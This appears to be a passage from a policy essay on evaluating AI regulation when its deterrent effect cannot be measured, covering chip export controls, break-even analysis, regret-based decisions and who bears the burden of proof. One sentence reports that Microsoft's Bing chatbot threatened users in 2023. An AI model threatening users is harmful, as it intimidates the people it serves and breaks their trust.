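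But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, warned at the same summit that the gap with the United States might be widening. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, so Tang had a strong reason to sound optimistic. That makes his warning more credible, though he may have cared more about chips than about the share price. By the summer, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of observations from an AI conference in Shanghai, still described the limits on computing power as real but described Chinese companies as adapting to them.

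FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours the controls, cites such statements as evidence of success. It also argues that the black market in chips "proves that export controls bite". Smuggling is a sign that legal chips are scarce, but if its disappearance would also count as proof, no observation could refute the claim. The founders' complaints are evidence that the controls deny them chips, but not that the controls deter smugglers, because a developer in Hangzhou who can't get enough chips doesn't know whether a distributor in Kuala Lumpur is afraid of prison.

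Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about significant risks, and a warning helps to protect them if shareholders later sue. AI companies therefore have reason to list regulation and lawsuits as risks even if neither has changed what they do. A specific cost is better evidence that a rule has had an effect. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement for the H20 chip would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion, and it later recorded $4.5 billion. The next month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. Both statements could be true, since a rule can cost Nvidia sales without holding China back, but Nvidia wanted Washington to relax the controls, which gave Huang a reason to criticise them.

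Internal documents that emerge in court seem more candid, but readers can mistake their purpose. In the 1970s a Ford memo compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the money value of the lives saved, and many people took it as Ford's private reason for selling the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford had written the memo for the federal safety regulator, and that it concerned fuel leaks when cars of any make rolled over. Because the memo was an argument against a proposed rule, it is weak evidence of whether Ford feared lawsuits. In AI cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers will also choose which documents to publicise, and they will prefer warnings that a company ignored to those it heeded.

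Whistleblowers' reports are also lopsided, because few people risk a career to report that their employer obeyed the law. Some whistleblowers also gain from an alarming story, since frightening news makes a defector more useful to his hosts. *Biohazard*, the memoir of Ken Alibek, a defector and former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons programme, calls the programme more successful than the Kremlin had ever dared to hope. Alibek agrees with Leitenberg that it had more than 40 sites, which is a reason to trust that part. Silence is hard to interpret too. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about risks.

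A survey can ask about acts that never happened, as competition authorities have done with cartels. But compliance staff at AI companies might say that a rule changed a lot, to make their company look responsible, or that it changed nothing, to argue for repeal. Researchers should ask for details they can check, such as which release the company delayed, for how many days, and who signed the decision.

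Researchers can ask awkward questions without learning any one person's answer. Suppose they give 400 chip distributors a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true. Another 400 get the same list plus "In the past year we refused an order because we feared prosecution." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference suggests that about 20% of the second group counted the extra statement. The researchers never learn which distributors did, so the distributors have little reason to lie. Even with 800 respondents, typical variation in the answers means the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 34%, so the method suits distributors much better than the dozen or so companies that train the largest models.

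## Deciding on a rule when its deterrent effect cannot be estimated

Governments usually have to decide on a rule before they have evidence of its effect, and if the rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster they may never get any. They can still work out how much the rule would have to achieve to be worth its cost, and then judge whether that is plausible. Economists call this break-even analysis.

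### Break-even analysis

A rule that costs C a year and guards against a loss of L is worth having if it cuts the yearly probability of that loss by at least

C ÷ L

If the rule costs $1 billion a year and the loss would be $1 trillion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the loss by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.9%. The required reduction is inversely proportional to the size of the loss.

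| Loss | Cut in yearly probability that justifies $1 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 1 point |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 points |

A rule can't remove more risk than exists, so the base rate matters even when the deterrent effect can't be estimated. If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.05%, even a perfect rule saves only $500 million a year on average, so it isn't worth $1 billion a year. If the chance is 0.5%, the rule has to remove at least a fifth of that risk to be worth its cost.

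Some rules reduce the damage from a disaster but not its likelihood. Suppose a rule on emergency shutdown would halve the damage from a $1 trillion disaster with a 0.2% chance of happening each year. It would save an average of 0.002 × $500 billion, or $1 billion a year, so it would break even at a cost of $1 billion a year even if it prevented no disasters.

The result depends on counting all the rule's costs and benefits. If a $1 billion rule also delays useful products worth $2 billion a year, the cut needed to justify it triples from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. If the rule causes no such delay, but the information that developers have to report is worth $400 million a year to regulators, the cut needed falls to 0.06 points.

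### Body scanners at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made this calculation for full-body scanners, partly because it expected them to deter bombers. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts their cost at $204.57 million a year. It values each life at $9.1 million and adds the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response.

| Aircraft destroyed | Direct loss | Attacks the scanners must avert to break even |
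|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | One every 5.25 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | One every 13.6 years |
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | One every 23.5 years |

TSA was following the White House's Circular A-4, which tells agencies to look for the break-even point when they can't put a value on the main benefits. According to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), the White House revised the circular in 2023 and restored the 2003 version in February 2025.

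TSA didn't say how often bombers would attack without the scanners, so nobody can tell from the rule whether averting one attack every five years is a realistic expectation. In 2001 and 2009, men tried to blow up airliners with bombs hidden in a shoe and in underwear. Passengers and crew stopped both men, who had boarded in Europe, where TSA doesn't run the checkpoints.

The cost is also in dispute. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, expected the scanners to cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014. To break even at that price, the scanners would have to save a 737 every 11 months or an A380 every four years. TSA nearly halved its staffing estimate between the draft and the final rule by counting only the hours staff spend on the machines.

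TSA did not count the harm to the economy if an attack made people afraid to fly, which could easily exceed the direct loss from the attack. On the cost side, it left out deaths among passengers who drive to avoid the scanners, although driving is more dangerous than flying. At $9.1 million a life, about 22 extra road deaths a year would double the cost of the rule. The free-market think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute and others raised the road deaths in court, but the D.C. Circuit found TSA's answer adequate and deferred to it on national security (*Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS*, 2017).

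TSA did the break-even calculation only after commenters on its draft rule asked for one. The Mercatus Center had complained that the agency had not estimated how much the scanners reduced the chance of an attack, and the final rule still has no such estimate. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog, confirmed that TSA had followed the required steps, which do not include showing that the break-even figure is realistic.

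The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends the method for cases like this. But he says in *Nonquantifiable* (Sunstein, 2013) that it is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefit. For example, if TSA had shown that the scanners would avert at least one attack a decade, its table would have supported them for the two larger aircraft but left the question open for the 737. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply in a law review, Sunstein also suggests borrowing benchmarks from other rules, such as the value of a statistical life.

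### An audit of counterterrorism spending

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied the method to the whole American effort at home. They estimate that spending rose by $75 billion a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they assume that the increase halves the losses from terrorism. It then breaks even if it averts any one of these:

- 150 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, at $500 million each
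- 15 attacks a year on the scale of the 2005 London bombings, at $5 billion each
- one attack like that of 11 September about every three years, at $200 billion

In the twelve years after 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. Mueller and Stewart think it implausible that many of the failed plots would have done $500 million of damage, and conclude that the increase in spending was probably too large. They judge the FBI's spending more favorably. Its counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion would break even by preventing one attack like that of 11 September every 60 years, if it removes 90% of the risk.

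Their figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated that the spending would need to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bomb in Times Square, or more than four a day. The 2014 paper puts that number at 150. If the annual budget was the same in both, the assumed value of preventing one attack rose from $45 million to $500 million. The 2014 paper also leaves out about $60 billion a year in private spending, lost privacy and time spent in queues, which would raise 150 to about 270. The conclusion holds under all these changes, which is a better reason to believe it than any one of the numbers.

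A defender of the spending can object that the 54 cases leave out everyone whom security measures deterred. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before the new measures were in place, and that a determined terrorist could easily find an unguarded target. The first point is a good one, because the threat existed in those months and the measures mostly did not. But the period was short, and the United States was also driving al-Qaeda out of its base in Afghanistan at the time, so the lull had more than one possible cause.

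Another objection is that governments know of plots they can't disclose. Mueller and Stewart reply that police agencies usually publicise their successes. A Washington Post reporter who asked officials for even general descriptions of secret plots received none.

Officials may also fear how their country would respond to an attack. The attacks of 2001 led the United States into expensive wars, so a measure that prevented another such war could be worth far more than $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart accept this reasoning but note that the country paid for both the wars and the extra security.

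### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes officials can list the possibilities but can't defend any probabilities for them. Economists call this ambiguity, and they have proposed several decision rules for it, which can lead to different choices.

Suppose a licensing scheme for AI training runs costs $3 billion a year. If the danger is real, disasters would cost an average of $10 billion a year without licensing and half that with it. If there is no danger, licensing would prevent nothing. The table shows the cost of the scheme plus the expected losses, in billions of dollars a year.

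| | Danger is real | No danger | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Don't license | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. If there is no danger, a government that requires licenses has spent $3 billion for nothing, so its regret is $3 billion. If the danger is real, a government that doesn't require them pays $10 billion when it could have paid $8 billion, so its regret is $2 billion.

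An official who wants to minimize the worst-case loss will license, because that loss is 8 with licensing and 10 without it. An official who wants to minimize the largest regret will not license, because that regret is 3 with licensing and 2 without it. If the scheme cost only $1 billion, both would license.

Minimising regret requires no estimate of how likely the danger is, but in this example it gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance, which is to license whenever the scheme costs less than $2.5 billion a year.

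The result can also depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose the options also include a ban that costs $6 billion a year and prevents every disaster. If the danger is real, the best choice now costs $6 billion, so the regret from not licensing rises to $4 billion. The largest regret from licensing is still $3 billion, and the largest from the ban is $6 billion. Licensing is now the choice with the smallest maximum regret, although neither licensing nor doing nothing has changed. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the decision.

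Bounds like those from the death penalty research would help more than a cleverer rule, because they can rule out some of the columns.

### Losses so large that they justify anything

If someone puts the loss at $1 quadrillion in a break-even analysis, a $1 billion rule needs to cut the yearly probability of that loss by only one in a million, and nobody can show that it doesn't. In *Rules for Robots*, a framework for AI regulation from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warns that almost any cost can look worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value even when there is only a tiny chance that the stranger is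 honest.

Mueller and Stewart found similar reasoning at the US Department of Homeland Security. To decide which targets to protect, the department often scored vulnerability and consequences together out of 80 and the likelihood of attack out of 20, then added the scores. A target that nobody will ever attack can score 80 out of 100 this way, whereas multiplying the scores would give it zero. In 2010 a National Research Council committee found the department's analysis of natural hazards sound, but found none of its methods for analyzing terrorism adequate for making decisions.

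Supporters of AI rules have good replies, though each of them asks something of the supporters too.

The chance of disaster may not be tiny. Pascal's mugging involves chances too small to argue about, but a supporter who can defend a one-in-a-hundred chance is making an ordinary case for insurance. Defending it requires setting out the steps. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that some developer is about to release a catastrophic system, and a one-in-ten chance that the rule makes that developer hold back. The rule then lowers the annual chance of disaster by one in ten thousand, so at $1 billion a year it breaks even if the disaster would cost $10 trillion. Critics can dispute either probability, which they can't do if the supporter only appeals to the end of the world.

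The size of a possible disaster also gives more weight to any way a rule could make that disaster more likely. Broughel points out that a pause in AI research might hold back careful developers and leave the lead to rogue states or criminals. If a rule cuts the chance of disaster by one in a million in one way and raises it by two in a million in another, a larger loss makes the rule look worse. Supporters therefore have to argue that a rule lowers the chance of disaster overall before they can use the size of the loss to justify it.

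Someone who thinks the loss is infinite still has to choose among ways of preventing it. Broughel suggests ranking the options by their cost per unit of risk removed. Mueller and Stewart similarly prefer the FBI's counterterrorism work to scanners and air marshals, which together cost nearly as much and, in their view, add almost no safety.

### Who has to prove what

Disputes about AI rules are often about which side should lose when evidence is missing. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year, seventeen researchers wrote that a "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks that motivate it.

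Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can block the collection of evidence. Developers know the most about what goes wrong and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Unprecedented harm also leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

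Casper and colleagues propose dividing rules into two kinds. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register models, write risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, since these rules produce the missing evidence.

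The gap between the camps has narrowed. By 2025 many of the seventeen were urging governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, record incidents after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They still want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also accept that governments may waste effort if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait.

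Broughel puts the burden on the government to show that a problem exists and is systemic, define success and the data that will measure it, list alternatives, including doing nothing, and rank them. If prevention and a market response rank about equally, Broughel would choose the market response out of respect for liberty.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, instead proposes that both sides agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a rule. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, the developer must secure it against theft and misuse. Until then, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing.

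| View | Who has to prove something | What happens until they do |
|---|---|---|
| Broughel | The government, that the problem is serious and the rule beats the alternatives | Existing law and markets deal with the problem |
| The seventeen researchers | The government, for highly committal rules | Researchers and officials gather evidence |
| Casper and colleagues | The government for substantive rules, opponents for process rules | Developers register, document and report |
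| Transformer | Whoever tests the model, that it has a dangerous ability | Developers plan and test |

Broughel's standard is reasonable for harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software. It is much harder to meet for a rule meant to deter a rare disaster, because a government that had to show the harm first could act only after a disaster. Broughel allows that extreme measures sometimes make sense against existential risks, but argues for leaving things to the market by default partly by counting scenarios. The market response does better in four of the eight scenarios and ties in the other four, which shows little unless the eight are about equally likely.

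Process rules are easy to justify on cost. If registration cost 20 developers $500,000 each per year, the $10 million total would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000. But registration won't reduce that chance if nobody reads the files. Casper and colleagues would therefore let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing because a plaintiff may find the documents, and a duty to record dangers would remove that option. The benefit Casper and colleagues hope for therefore depends partly on deterrence, which would need to be tested like any other deterrent effect.

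Transformer's plan shifts the debate to the tests for the dangerous ability. A developer has a commercial reason not to find that ability, so the outcome depends on who runs the tests.

### Rules designed to be tested

A government that adopts a rule on weak evidence can arrange to have better evidence later. Each of the following designs has a precedent and a drawback.

An agency can publish predictions of a rule's effects, as BIS did in January 2026 when it forecast 100 more licence applications a year under its new policy on H200-class chips. Anyone can now compare the forecast with the actual number. Publishing predictions costs very little money, but officials risk being publicly wrong, so they will be tempted to predict only what they are sure of.

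In 1997 Mexico launched a programme that paid poor rural families whose children went to school and to clinics. Officials staggered the start to measure the programme's effect, using a lottery to choose 320 of 506 villages to begin in 1998. The other 186 joined about a year and a half later. Until then, researchers could compare the two groups, but poor families in the 186 villages went without the money.

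The same trade-off arises with a safety rule. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and prevents either $3 billion of harm a year or none, with equal chances. Starting it a year late in half the country loses $1 billion if it works and saves $500 million if it doesn't, an expected loss of $250 million. If comparing the two halves shows that the rule is useless, repealing it saves $1 billion a year from then on. But the difference between the halves has to be detectable, which it could be for false chip orders but not for rare disasters. Smugglers might also spoil the comparison by moving to the half where the rule hasn't started.

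*Auditing at random.* For decades the US Internal Revenue Service picked tax returns at random and checked them line by line to estimate how much tax people were failing to pay. Many honest taxpayers had to go through these audits. In 1995, facing budget cuts and complaints about the burden, the agency shelved the next round, and it did no more random audits until the early 2000s. Random inspections also catch fewer serious offenders than targeted ones, as the field trials on pollution show.

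*Recording incidents before the penalties start.* Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and other aviation workers. To encourage reporting, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Waiving penalties weakens deterrence somewhat. Voluntary reports can't show how common incidents are, since nobody knows how many go unreported.

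In early 2025, Casper and colleagues found that only two of the seven jurisdictions they compared, Brazil and the EU, required AI developers to report incidents. The EU has a rough baseline for judging the effect of fines, because its duties on the largest models began a year before the Commission could fine anyone. But if reports rise after fines become possible in August 2026, the fines may have made developers more willing to report, so the Commission would also need an independent count of incidents.

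*Setting an expiry date.* In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years, and ordered a study of the effects. The researchers could not find a clear effect on gun violence, partly because millions of older magazines remained legal to own and sell. The ban lapsed in 2004, before those magazines had run out and its effect without them could be studied. An end date forces a review, but the review can come before there is enough evidence, and people can wait for the rule to end. A Chinese developer who expects the proposed bar on Blackwell chips to end after 18 months might wait instead of buying smuggled ones. Evaluators could then credit the penalties with restraint that would disappear if Congress made the bar permanent.
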